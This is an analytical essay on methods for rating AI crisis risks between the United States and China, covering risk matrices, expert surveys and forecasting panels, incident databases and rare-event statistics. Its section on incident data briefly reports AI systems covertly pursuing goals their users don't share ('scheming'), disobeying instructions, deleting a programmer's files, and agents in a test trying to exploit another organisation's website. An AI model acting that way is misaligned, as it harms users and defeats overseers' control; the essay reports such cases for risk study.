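The ranking is very sensitive to the probability of C, and nobody has the data to tell whether that probability is 1 in 2,000 or 1 in 200. Moving from the lower figure to the higher one raises C's expected harm from 5 to 50, far above B's, and raises its gain from acting now to 10, twice A's. A much smaller increase would also change the ranking, because C overtakes B on expected harm once its probability exceeds 1 in 500, and overtakes A on the gain from acting now once it exceeds 1 in 400.

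A's lead over B on the gain from acting now is more robust. The difference between A's two preventable shares could fall from 50 percentage points to just over 20 before B caught up. But hardly anyone collects estimates of how much harm a delay would add, so a real ministry would have to start by asking for them.

### Why a risk matrix can mislead

Many organisations avoid such calculations by using a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one side and harm on the other. Each cell has a label or a colour, usually running from green for low risk to red for high risk. Here is a typical one with the three invented risks in place:

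| | Harm under 100 | Harm 100 to 1,000 | Harm over 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability over 15% | Medium (A) | High | High |
| Probability 1% to 15% | Low | Medium (B) | High |
| Probability under 1% | Low | Low | Medium (C) |

All three risks get the same label, although B's expected harm is four times C's. Raising C's probability tenfold, to 0.5%, doesn't change its label, because the probability is still under 1%. Moving the lowest boundary for harm from 100 to 40 would make A a high risk, even though the risk itself is the same.

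In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the American risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox found that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, in some cases less than 10%. Most of the other pairs share a label or fall in cells whose ranges overlap.

Cox's strongest criticism concerns risks whose likelihood falls as their harm rises. In his example, a matrix has two rows and two columns, likelihood and harm both run from 0 to 1 with boundaries at 0.5, and the two always add up to 0.75. A risk with a likelihood of 0.4 and a harm of 0.35 is "low", because both numbers are below the boundary. A risk with a likelihood of 0.7 and a harm of 0.05 is "medium". Yet the expected harm of the "low" risk is 0.14, four times that of the "medium" one. Every "low" risk in this example has a higher expected harm than every "medium"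 risk, so a manager who followed the labels would do worse than one who tossed a coin. AI crises probably resemble this case more than most risks do, since small errors are common and catastrophes are rare.

Cox also showed that a matrix can't have a red cell in its bottom row if it is to be consistent, meaning that every red risk has a higher expected harm than every green one. The bottom row includes risks with a probability close to zero, so their expected harm is also close to zero. A consistent matrix would therefore never mark interference with nuclear command as red. Many governments would colour that cell red anyway. They may have good reasons to fear a catastrophe more than its expected harm suggests, but the colour then reflects a value judgement that isn't explicit in the matrix.

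Defenders such as the risk consultant Julian Talbot reply that a matrix is mainly useful for structuring a discussion and communicating the result. This is partly right. If an American official puts an event in the top left cell and a Chinese official puts it in the bottom right, they can see that they disagree about both likelihood and harm and explain their reasons. A matrix also gives people who have no numbers a place to start.

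This defence works for a risk's position in the grid but not for its label, because two officials who both write "medium" may think they agree when one means A and the other means C. A group that wants a matrix for discussion could leave the cells blank and write a range for each risk, such as "between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 200", but it shouldn't use the result to divide a budget.

Including urgency as a third score makes matters worse. Multiplying three scores from 1 to 5 has the same defect as adding up levels of harm. It may also count likelihood or severity twice, because people tend to call a risk urgent when they think it is likely or severe.

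### When to keep several rankings

A single ranking is best when one organisation has to divide one budget, can express the harms in a common unit, and can estimate probabilities well enough that plausible errors don't change the order. A bank that insures itself against several kinds of fraud may meet these conditions, but two governments discussing military AI do not.

For them, separate rankings have a practical advantage, because different decisions need different information:

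- *Severity* shows which events need an emergency plan even if they are very unlikely. Interference with nuclear command belongs on this list whether its probability is 1 in 200 or 1 in 2,000.
- *Expected harm* is a better basis for long-term spending, provided that somebody can defend the probabilities.
- *The gain from acting now* should decide the agenda for the next few months. It would bring A's missile-warning contract to the top before the signature, even though the software is eight years from service.

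Sun writes about ranking risks "by urgency and potential harm" but doesn't say that the two must be combined into one score, so rating them separately is compatible with Sun's wording. Separate ratings also make disagreements easier to locate. If the two governments agree on how bad a grid attack would be but not on whether preventing one can wait, a combined score would hide their agreement.

Separate lists give officials more room to pick the one that favours their own programme. They could limit this by deciding which list governs which decision before anyone fills in the numbers. Some risks will be near the top of every list and need no further argument about method. For the rest, the most useful addition is the probability at which each would pass the risks above it. On the list for expected harm, C's entry would be 1 in 1,000 to pass A and 1 in 500 to pass B.

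## How far can expert ratings be trusted?

A ranking like the ministry's needs probabilities, and for events that have never happened, these usually come from experts. The largest recent exercise of this kind is the Delphi study behind the five-level scale of harm. Sun can't have had its results in mind when he complained about subjective ratings in November 2025, because the study was then in its last round and the results came out only in June 2026.

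### How the Delphi study worked

Saeri and colleagues recruited 272 experts from 37 countries. They emailed people in a database they had compiled, asked participants to nominate colleagues, used professional networks, and let anyone apply through a public form. Applicants needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance. Of the 826 people they invited by email or through colleagues, 163 completed the survey.

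Of the 211 experts with a stated region, 167 were from North America or Europe and 17 were from Asia. Only 12 experts worked for governments and nine for frontier AI companies.

The experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they estimated how likely each level of harm was over the next five years in two scenarios. Under "business as usual", nobody takes additional measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", governments and organisations make cost-effective efforts. The experts also judged who was most vulnerable to each risk and who was responsible for dealing with it.

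The first round took place in September 2025. The experts could revise their ratings in October and November, after reading one another's comments. In all, 214 people completed the three rounds.

These five risks had the highest average severity:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | 95% confidence interval | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
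| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 17% to 26% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12% to 22% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15% to 28% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12% to 25% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 9% to 18% | 5% to 10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers systems that could cause mass harm, whether or not a human intends it, through means such as deception or weapons design. "Competitive dynamics" includes races between states, which don't clearly fit any of Sun's three initiators.

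Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years. With mitigations, five risks stayed above 10%: the three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). None of the 24 fell below 5%.

The study gives much stronger evidence that experts are worried than of which risks worry them most. The average severities of the top five risks differ by only 0.05 points, and their confidence intervals overlap. When all the experts picked up to three risks that concerned them most, only 27% chose the most popular option, weapons and cyberattacks. If everyone had picked three at random, each risk would have got 12.5%.

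The experts agreed more about who is exposed. They considered users and the general public the most vulnerable, and gave most of the responsibility to governments, regulators and the developers of general-purpose AI. They rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable sectors. But they agreed mostly on the extreme ratings. They reached consensus on 81% of the "extremely vulnerable" ratings for different actors and on only 14% of the "moderately vulnerable" ones.

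Saeri and colleagues have published their data but give no figures for how much the answers changed between rounds, so a reader can't tell how far the discussion brought the experts together. Some comments describe a change of mind. For example, one expert raised the ratings for competitive dynamics after reading what others had written. Another expert, however, wrote "I stand by my prior estimates". The survey form also filled in each person's earlier answers, which saved time but made it easy to leave them unchanged.

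### What the experts meant by a catastrophe

The experts' comments show that they differed in how they applied the scale's threshold for a catastrophe, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

One expert pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year lost their jobs for a year, the loss would count as catastrophic even if society was flourishing overall. Another wrote that AI scams had already passed "the catastrophic threshold of $20b per year", a figure apparently reached by dividing $100 billion by five years. A third asked whether to count all the harm an AI system does or only the harm beyond what would have happened without it.

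These differences matter a great deal for Sun's purpose. A million separate frauds may cost $100 billion, but they are not a crisis that two governments must respond to within an hour.

The published percentages are also averages, which a minority can pull up. If 80 experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 2% and 20 put it at 80%, the average is 17.6%, although most of the experts think a catastrophe is very unlikely. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts disagreed most about how much probability to give to the worst outcomes.

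In a footnote, they warn that the figures describe beliefs, not "calibrated real-world frequencies", and that small changes in the anchors could move a risk across the 10% line. Yet they argue that many risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. The guidelines they cite are for dams, where engineers can inspect the concrete and study past floods, and a 10% estimate for power centralisation doesn't have that kind of evidence behind it.

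Coverage of the ratings soon left out the caveats. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* opened with a one-in-five chance of harm "that could kill millions", though a purely financial loss would also have counted. It then presented the five risks with the highest average severity as those with the highest chance of catastrophe. Its list includes false information, which the experts gave a 12.8% chance of causing a catastrophe, but omits AI systems that pursue their own goals, which they gave about a 17% chance.

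### A panel that can be checked

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since the summer of 2025. LEAP regularly surveys AI experts, about 60 "superforecasters" (people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments) and about 1,400 members of the public. Many of its questions will eventually have a definite answer.

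Between May and June 2026, the panel estimated the chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened, would happen by 2031. Multiplying these two groups' medians by one in four gives a rough chance of 15% to 18% by 2031.

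This is surprisingly low beside the Delphi results. An event that kills 50 people ought to be far more likely than one that kills a million, and LEAP's question covers every kind of AI risk, yet the Delphi experts gave 21.5% to dangerous capabilities alone. The gap may exist because LEAP asked about a single event, while the Delphi experts could add up losses over five years or count damage to democracy. It may also exist because LEAP reports medians, which a worried minority can't pull up as easily as a mean. Whatever the reason, comparing the two sets of percentages without reading the questions could mislead.

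Experts and superforecasters mostly agree. *Introducing LEAP* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) reports that experts tend to expect more progress in AI than superforecasters do where the two groups differ, and much faster progress than the public does. Computer scientists, economists and people in industry and policy don't differ systematically.

But individuals within each group differ a lot. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) attributes about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts to disagreement between them and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. An official who consults only one adviser will therefore see only about half of the uncertainty, even if that adviser is candid.

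The assumed speed of AI progress makes an even bigger difference. LEAP's experts also estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert puts it at 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100 if progress is slow, and at 1% and 10% if progress is rapid. Two experts who agree about how dangerous a given system would be can therefore give very different ratings if they disagree about when it will arrive.

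#### Which questions have been answered

Few of LEAP's questions can have resolved yet, but one probably has. For that question, the panel estimated the chance that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2027, 2030 and 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The median forecast for 2040 was 60%.

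In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and the company's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). Fortune (2026) had reported in September that OpenAI said it had solved another, the Navier–Stokes problem. The institute doesn't appear to have announced a resolution, but the Riemann proof seems to meet the wording. A proof 14 years before the deadline doesn't refute a 60% forecast, but it does suggest that the panel was too cautious.

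The institute's older tournament has a longer record. In 2022, it gathered forecasts from 169 experts and superforecasters, and 38 of the 172 questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with the outcomes:

- Experts had given an average probability of 25% to the progress that AI actually made on four benchmarks, and superforecasters only 10%. For a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI achieved in July 2025, the figures were 8.6% and 2.3%.
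- Both groups were too optimistic about green technology. They expected far more capture of carbon dioxide from the air by 2024 than took place.
- Over all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did much better than the public.
- Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue".

None of these questions was about AI harm. LEAP should offer a first test of how well experts forecast such harm in 2027, when the FBI publishes its figure for 2026 cybercrime losses. The median expert expects losses of $25 billion if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid, up from nearly $21 billion in 2025.

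### What makes judgement reliable

Weather forecasters are the standard example of experts whose probabilities match how often events happen. Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found in the 1970s that when American forecasters gave a 30% chance of rain, it rained about 30% of the time. The forecasters had a precise question, and they found out every day whether they had been right. People who rate the risk of an AI-powered war have neither a precise question nor regular feedback.

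Even professionals find it hard to write a precise question. LEAP once asked panelists what percentage of the panel would say, in 2030, that AI progress had been "rapid". The average answer was 23%, which the institute first reported as the probability of rapid progress. But the expected share of the panel can differ from that probability. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 20% chance of rapid progress, and expects 80% of the panel to say progress was rapid if it was, and 10% to say so if it wasn't. The expert's best answer is then 24% (0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10%). The institute corrected its report after readers complained, but it can't know how many panelists had misread the question.

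A precise question can also miss what people care about. LEAP asked when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June 2026, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models.

When outcomes are slow to arrive, experts can get feedback from each other, which is the idea behind a Delphi study. This can correct a misunderstanding or raise an argument that someone had missed, but forecasters need outcomes to learn that the whole group is wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes how LEAP has begun to repeat some of its questions to track changes of opinion.

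Combining forecasts also improves accuracy, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation.

### Weighting experts by their record

If some experts are better than others, it seems wasteful to give them all an equal say. Roger Cooke, a mathematician then at Delft University of Technology, developed the best-known alternative, the "classical model", and explained it in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). It works like this:

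1. An analyst adds test questions to the survey. The analyst knows the answers, or soon will, but the experts don't.
2. For every question, each expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. The true value should fall below the low one 5% of the time, below the middle one half of the time and below the high one 95% of the time.
3. The analyst calculates each expert's *calibration*, which is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.
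4. The analyst also calculates *information*, which is higher when the expert's ranges are narrower.
5. An expert's weight is calibration times information, or zero if calibration is below a cut-off.

To calculate calibration, the analyst finds the share of true values in each of the four intervals that the three numbers create. These shares are *s*₁ to *s*₄, and the ideal shares, *p*₁ to *p*₄, are 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05. With *N* test questions, the analyst computes 2*N* × Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ) and looks up the result in a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

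Suppose three experts answer 20 test questions about military AI and then estimate the chance that an AI error will cause a border clash within five years. The information scores and estimates in this table are invented, and the misses are split evenly between too high and too low.

| | Answers inside the expert's range | Calibration | Information | Weight | Estimated chance of a clash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
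| Expert 1 | 18 of 20 | 0.97 | 1.0 | 51% | 4% |
| Expert 2 | 16 of 20 | 0.62 | 1.5 | 49% | 8% |
| Expert 3 | 12 of 20 | 0.006 | 2.0 | 0% | 30% |

The combined estimate is 14% with equal weights and 6% with Cooke's weights and a cut-off of 0.05. Expert 3 gave the narrowest ranges and would probably sound the most authoritative in a meeting, but eight of the 20 correct answers fell outside those ranges.

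Whether weighting experts by their performance helps in practice is disputed. Robert Clemen argued in 2008 that the method's advantage was doubtful on questions not used to set the weights. The fair test is to set the weights with some of the test questions and score the result on the others. Colson and Cooke (2017) did this for 33 studies in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of them on a score that combines calibration and information. But the gain came from narrower ranges, and equal weights did better on calibration alone.

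A contest among AI forecasting programs gives some support to Cooke's approach. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of the ten best programs practically matched a team of ten professional human forecasters, while a team of all 274 programs did far worse. Dropping weak forecasters may matter more than fine-tuning the weights of good ones.

The main difficulty with AI crises is finding test questions that are similar enough to the real ones. An expert who can estimate how often operators overrule a drone's software may know nothing about how Beijing would react to a jammed radar. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with how worried they were about long-term risks, so weighting their views by accuracy would not have settled their disagreement.

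### Events that have no statistics

The best argument for asking experts is that there is often no alternative. Suppose no AI error has started a war in ten years. Even if the true probability of such a war were 25% a year, there would be about a 6% chance of seeing none in ten years (0.75 to the tenth power), so the record alone can hardly rule out an intolerable risk.

Experts can do better than a count of past wars because they know how things work. For example, if the sensors for country A's missile-warning software produce 20 false signals a year, the software accepts 5% of them as real, and officers fail to catch 1% of those, then one false warning will go undetected per century on average (20 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.01 a year). Engineers can measure the first two numbers in tests. Former officers can estimate the third, and they will also know that it rises steeply if the time for checking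 falls from 30 minutes to three.

Nuclear engineers used this approach before they had any serious accidents at commercial American reactors to count. The US government's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 broke possible accidents into chains of smaller failures, and found that small leaks and human error were important dangers. A 1978 review endorsed the study's general method but concluded that it greatly understated its uncertainty. In 1979, a stuck valve and operator mistakes led to a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. AI experts, too, can often identify where a system is likely to fail, even when their estimates of how often it will fail shouldn't be trusted.

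### Mistakes that experts share

Averaging the ratings of more experts reduces only the errors they don't share. If the errors of *n* experts have an average correlation of *ρ*, the average of their ratings is about as reliable as that of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent experts. With 272 experts and a correlation of 0.3, that is 3.3 independent experts. The value of 0.3 is only an illustration, but experts who read the same papers and attend the same conferences can't be fully independent.

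Forecasts of AI progress show how this happens. Experts and superforecasters have different training, yet in 2022 both groups underestimated progress on the same benchmarks. They have done better since. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, median forecasts for 2025 were mostly close, but they were 20 percentage points too low on a cybersecurity benchmark, which is especially relevant to rating the risk of cyberattacks.

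An average rating also means little when experts disagree about whether a risk is plausible at all. On AI systems that pursue their own goals, some Delphi experts expected models that could carry out long cyberattacks by 2030, while others considered the risk implausible because current AI has no goals. The danger is large if the first group is right and very small if the second is, so an average of their ratings reflects neither view.

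Experts' interests may also bias their ratings. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk probably worry about it more than their colleagues do, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge, and those who specialise in one danger may exaggerate it. Employees of AI companies may instead understate the risks. The evidence that experts are alarmist is mixed, though, because LEAP's superforecasters thought a major harm event more likely than its experts did.

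National interests are a bigger obstacle to Sun's purpose. The Delphi study had 17 panelists from all of Asia, too few to represent Chinese opinion, and a Chinese official could reasonably refuse to accept its ratings as a common baseline. A panel with equal numbers of Americans and Chinese would be fairer, but its members might rate their own country's weapons as safer than the other's.

### What better methods can fix

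Many of the Delphi study's faults can be fixed. The researchers could ask about single events as well as yearly totals, collect separate probabilities for deaths and financial losses, and publish medians and the spread of answers alongside the averages. They could also recruit more people from Asia and report how much each round changed the ratings. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists framing effects, selection bias and anchoring among the weaknesses of expert surveys, and careful design can reduce all three.

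A consistent bias can also be corrected if there are enough outcomes to measure it. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, found that its experts were too pessimistic, so its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) gives corrected forecasts alongside the originals. Nobody can correct forecasts of AI wars this way, because there have been no AI wars to compare them with.

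AI may make some of this work cheaper. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but that it is not yet clear how well they handle conditional ones. Governments most need to ask conditional questions, such as how much a rule on checking AI-generated intelligence would reduce the risk of a clash. AI models trained on the same texts may also make the same mistakes.

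Other faults will remain whichever method is used. People who have never seen a secret weapon's test results can't learn from a survey how reliable it is. Scoring can't discourage officials from giving self-serving answers about events that may not happen for decades. And feedback can correct factual errors, but it can't resolve a disagreement about whether an authoritarian takeover is worse than a million deaths.

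### Is Sun right about subjectivity?

Sun is right that the ratings are subjective. In the most thorough study available, the top five risks are practically tied, the experts understood "catastrophe" in different ways, and no one can check the probabilities until 2030. Two governments shouldn't use such numbers to divide a budget or set off an alarm.

But his remedy treats standardisation and objectivity as if they had to go together. The Delphi study is standardised, since everyone used the same scale, scenarios and definitions, but it is still subjective. LEAP's forecasts are just as subjective, but they are more useful because many of them can be publicly shown to be wrong. Most expert ratings lack a record of how often the raters have been right.

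The United States and China could start to build a track record for their experts by asking them modest questions. Each side's experts could estimate how many notifications will pass through the incident channel in the next six months, or how many of them will turn out to involve a technical flaw. The answers would arrive soon enough to show whose estimates deserve more weight, at least on questions of that kind. The experts' views on nuclear war would still be opinions, and the two governments should label them that way.

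## What data could ratings rest on?

Public collections of AI incidents hold thousands of cases, but few resemble the military crises that Sun wants data on. Armed forces have more relevant records but keep most of them secret, so analysts also use simulations and mathematical models.

### What the incident databases count

The AI Incident Database contains reports of harm and near harm, mostly from the press. By mid-November 2026, it had reached Incident 1828, in which AI agents in a safety test tried to exploit weaknesses in another organisation's website. That is an entry number, so the total may be slightly lower. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, gives the database's figures as 362 incidents in 2025 and 233 in 2024. News articles often repeat these figures, but they aren't independent confirmation because the figures all come from the same database.

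The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is much larger because software fills it from the news. It listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards in early December, up from about 17,048 in mid-September. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to harm, and the software applies this definition broadly. Of the nine entries dated 2 December, five were warnings, including Elon Musk telling interviewers that AI could wipe out humanity and the Greek prime minister telling students about deepfakes. Another entry was Anthropic's settlement with authors over pirated books, which dates from 2025.

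A third collection comes from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London research organisation. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) reports a search of public posts for cases of "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its users don't share. The researchers wanted evidence from real use because a model may do things in a laboratory test that it never does outside one. The centre now runs an observatory that has recorded more than 1,600 loss-of-control incidents in 2026, according to Eastern Eye (2026). *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu, puts the total at 1,664 by 9 August, including 306 in July, nearly twice as many as in June. It adds that most of the incidents did no substantial damage.

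| Collection | What one entry can be | Latest figure | How cases get in |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | A reported harm or near harm | Incident 1828 (mid-November 2026) | Editors select and research reports |
| OECD monitor | A harm, a possible harm or a warning | About 19,565 (early December 2026) | Software scans the news |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | An AI system acting against its user's wishes | 1,664 (9 August 2026) | Researchers search posts on X |

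Nobody can add these figures together, because the collections overlap and use different units. The centre published its study of nearly 700 cases in March, and the OECD's software recorded the whole study as a single entry, *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026). An analyst could therefore count the same evidence as one incident or as nearly 700.

### How reporting distorts the counts

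An incident enters a database only if someone notices it, reports it and thinks it worth recording. Eastern Eye explains that most of the observatory's cases this year came from software developers who posted about their own work. So an AI agent that deletes a programmer's files is more likely to be recorded than one that quietly alters a hospital's records. The observatory therefore expects its figures to be too low.

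Editors' interests also affect which incidents are recorded. The AI Incident Database added 148 entries between May and July 2026, and at least 15 of them concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton (2026) explains in *AI Incident Roundup* that reports of manipulated media around Kosovo's election led him to search the local press and work backwards. The entries are useful for studying Kosovo, but treating the batch as a sample of the world would suggest that about a tenth of all AI incidents happen there. The batch also includes a wrongful arrest from 2021 and a failed earthquake warning from 2023. Such late additions change the counts for past years, as Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns.

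California offers a rare chance to measure how much reliance on news coverage distorts incident data. Companies that test self-driving cars there must report every collision to the state within ten days, whether or not a journalist hears of it. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these mandatory reports with the AI Incident Database. From 2019 to early 2025, the state recorded up to 22 collisions a month and the database up to four incidents. The monthly counts had a correlation of only 0.12, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together and 0 that they were unrelated. Allowing for reporting delays raised the correlation to no more than 0.2.

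The worst mismatch came in October 2023, when the company Cruise suspended its cars after one dragged a pedestrian. Cruise had been reporting six to eight collisions a month, and that number fell to almost none. But the database showed a rise in incidents, because the suspension drew heavy news coverage.

### A rising count is not a rising rate

The database's incident count rose by 55% from 2024 to 2025, but whether incidents per use rose or fell depends on how much AI use grew. Incidents per use fell by about 22% if use doubled, but rose by about 20% if use grew by only 30%.

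Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* reports that the OECD's monthly count of AI incidents reached 435 at the start of 2026, and that more cases are recorded as companies deploy more systems. The OECD says that incidents have declined as a share of all AI news. That share can fall without AI getting safer, for example when journalists write more about AI companies' stock prices.

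Calculating an incident rate requires a measure of exposure, which for cars is the distance driven. Between December 2020 and November 2024, self-driving cars covered 23.4 million miles in California, and the AI Incident Database recorded 39 incidents, or 1.67 per million miles. Abraham and colleagues found that the monthly number of incidents stayed flat while the rate per mile declined, although the decline was small enough to be due to chance. Even this rate is rough, because it counts only miles driven in California but includes some incidents that happened elsewhere.

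Most AI has no standard measure of use comparable to miles driven. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues used the popularity of eight free software tools among programmers as a stand-in for use. After adjusting for this and for public interest in the topic, they found that deepfake incidents had jumped to a higher level in March 2022 and stayed there for 43 months. The situation counted as "endemic and mitigated" under one set of their rules and "endemic and unmitigated" under another. They chose the second label because nobody had shown that any measure was reducing the problem at its root.

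Their conclusion is awkward for Sun, because they had better data than anyone has on military AI and still found automatic methods inadequate. They recommend that experts who know the technology examine the data and declare what phase a type of incident has reached, much as health officials do with an epidemic. They could identify when Waymo and Cruise had expanded on California's roads using only the database and their own knowledge of the industry, while the statistical methods had largely missed these expansions.

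### Whether people code the same case alike

Someone also has to decide how serious each incident was and what caused it. Researchers check such decisions by having two people code the same cases separately. They usually correct the result for lucky matches with a statistic such as Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Abraham and colleagues sorted months into phases twice, first with the database and then with California's records. The results matched in 15.3% of months, against 9.7% expected by chance, so kappa was (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097), or 0.06.

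Human coders do better than that, but not well enough for a firm ranking. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) coded 1,331 reported incidents involving children, most of them from the OECD's monitor. Two team members coded each case, and the team measured their agreement on 150 random cases before they discussed their differences. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* reports a test of the tracker's severity scale on ten incidents, each rated ten times.

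| Decision | Study | Agreement (1 = perfect, 0 = chance) |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of harm the child suffered | Jiao and colleagues | 0.73 |
| Which failure was most directly responsible | Jiao and colleagues | 0.67 |
| Whether to flag a plausible worst case when the harm was unconfirmed | Jiao and colleagues | 0.58 |
| How severe each kind of harm was | MIT | 0.31 |

The studies use slightly different statistics, so small gaps between rows mean little. By a common convention, researchers draw firm conclusions only from values above 0.80 and tentative ones from values between 0.67 and 0.80. Jiao and colleagues therefore treat their findings about causes as provisional.

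Sun's proposal depends on the weaker rows, because his "initiator" is close to "which failure was responsible" and his "potential harm" is close to the worst case. Jiao and colleagues also report that coders disagreed most where the line between categories is blurred, for example between improper and malicious use, which is the difference between a careless company and a criminal. These coders belonged to one research team and shared a codebook, so officials from rival governments would probably agree less.

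MIT describes the human experts' agreement of 0.31 as only "fair", so matching them is weak evidence that the tracker's AI ratings are reliable. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the best models in the test, gave the same answer on repeated runs 94% of the time. This makes it a convenient rater, though it could be repeating the same wrong answers.

Disagreements about severity matter more once somebody turns the ratings into weights. Abraham and colleagues gave 75 self-driving incidents 1 point if they were negligible, 3 if minor, 10 if substantial and 50 if severe. They took the ratings from a field that records an incident's impact on national security. By that measure, 33 incidents were negligible, 39 minor, three substantial and none severe, for a total of 180 points. Neither the fatal Tesla crash of 2016 nor the fatal Uber crash of 2018 was rated severe, while allegations that Tesla had misrepresented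 its software were rated substantial. Rating just the two crashes as severe would increase the total by more than half.

Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the field is subjective and probably reflects political or regulatory impact more than injury. They recommend using an established crash-injury scale instead, which would work for cars but not for near misses between navies.

### What armed forces could record

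Sun's complaint that there is too little data on military failures is true of public data. For instance, the AI Incident Database includes the strike on the Iranian school, but the entry's title describes the targeting system only as "purportedly AI-enabled". The armed forces could know much more.

*Error logs* are potentially the best source, because a navy knows how often it uses its own systems. If country A's drones classify 200,000 ships in a year and crews find 40 mistakes, the known error rate is 1 in 5,000. A newspaper that reported all 40 mistakes couldn't calculate that rate without knowing the total number of classifications. Logs could also test another of Sun's worries, that the people supposed to control military AI often just approve what it recommends. If operators accept 99.9% of recommendations after looking at them for two seconds, they probably have control in name only.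 But logs, like Sun's reports, miss the errors that nobody noticed.

Rivals can't get the missing data by observing each other. Kahl, in his reply to Sisson, points out that observers can hardly tell a drone or satellite with AI software from one without it. Country B therefore can't count country A's AI deployments, so it can't work out their failure rate even if it sees every failure. Kahl suggests that the two countries brief each other on safety lessons after exercises, which would provide a little of this information.

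*Test results* include the exact number of trials, but the testers choose the conditions. A test in which a drone correctly identifies 10,000 ships in clear weather doesn't measure how well it would do in evening glare. Tests can still give useful warnings if somebody acts on them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found in 2005 that the system for identifying friendly aircraft had already performed poorly in many training exercises.

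*Near-miss reports* show how an accident could happen and what stopped it, but they are a poor guide to how often such problems occur. NASA, which has collected confidential safety reports from American pilots and others since 1976, warns that voluntary reports can't show frequency. Military reporting is even less complete. The public knows about the operation against the Chinese ship only because people talked to CNN, and it doesn't know how many similar errors there have been.

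### What 300 quiet deployments prove

Suppose that A has sent out its drones 300 times without a crisis. That is some evidence that the risk is low, but far too little to show that it is practically zero.

Let *p* be the chance of a crisis on each deployment. If the deployments are independent and equally risky, the chance of no crisis in *n* deployments is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that fits the record at 95% confidence, statisticians look for the *p* that would give such a clean record only 5% of the time:

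(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 / *n*.

For 300 deployments, the limit is 3 / 300, or 1%. If the true rate were 1%, A would still have had about a 5% chance of seeing no crisis so far. The true rate may be far lower, but A can't tell that from its record alone. If A plans 500 deployments next year, it can't rule out a rate that would produce five crises on average. To lower the limit to 1 in 10,000, A would need 30,000 deployments without a crisis.

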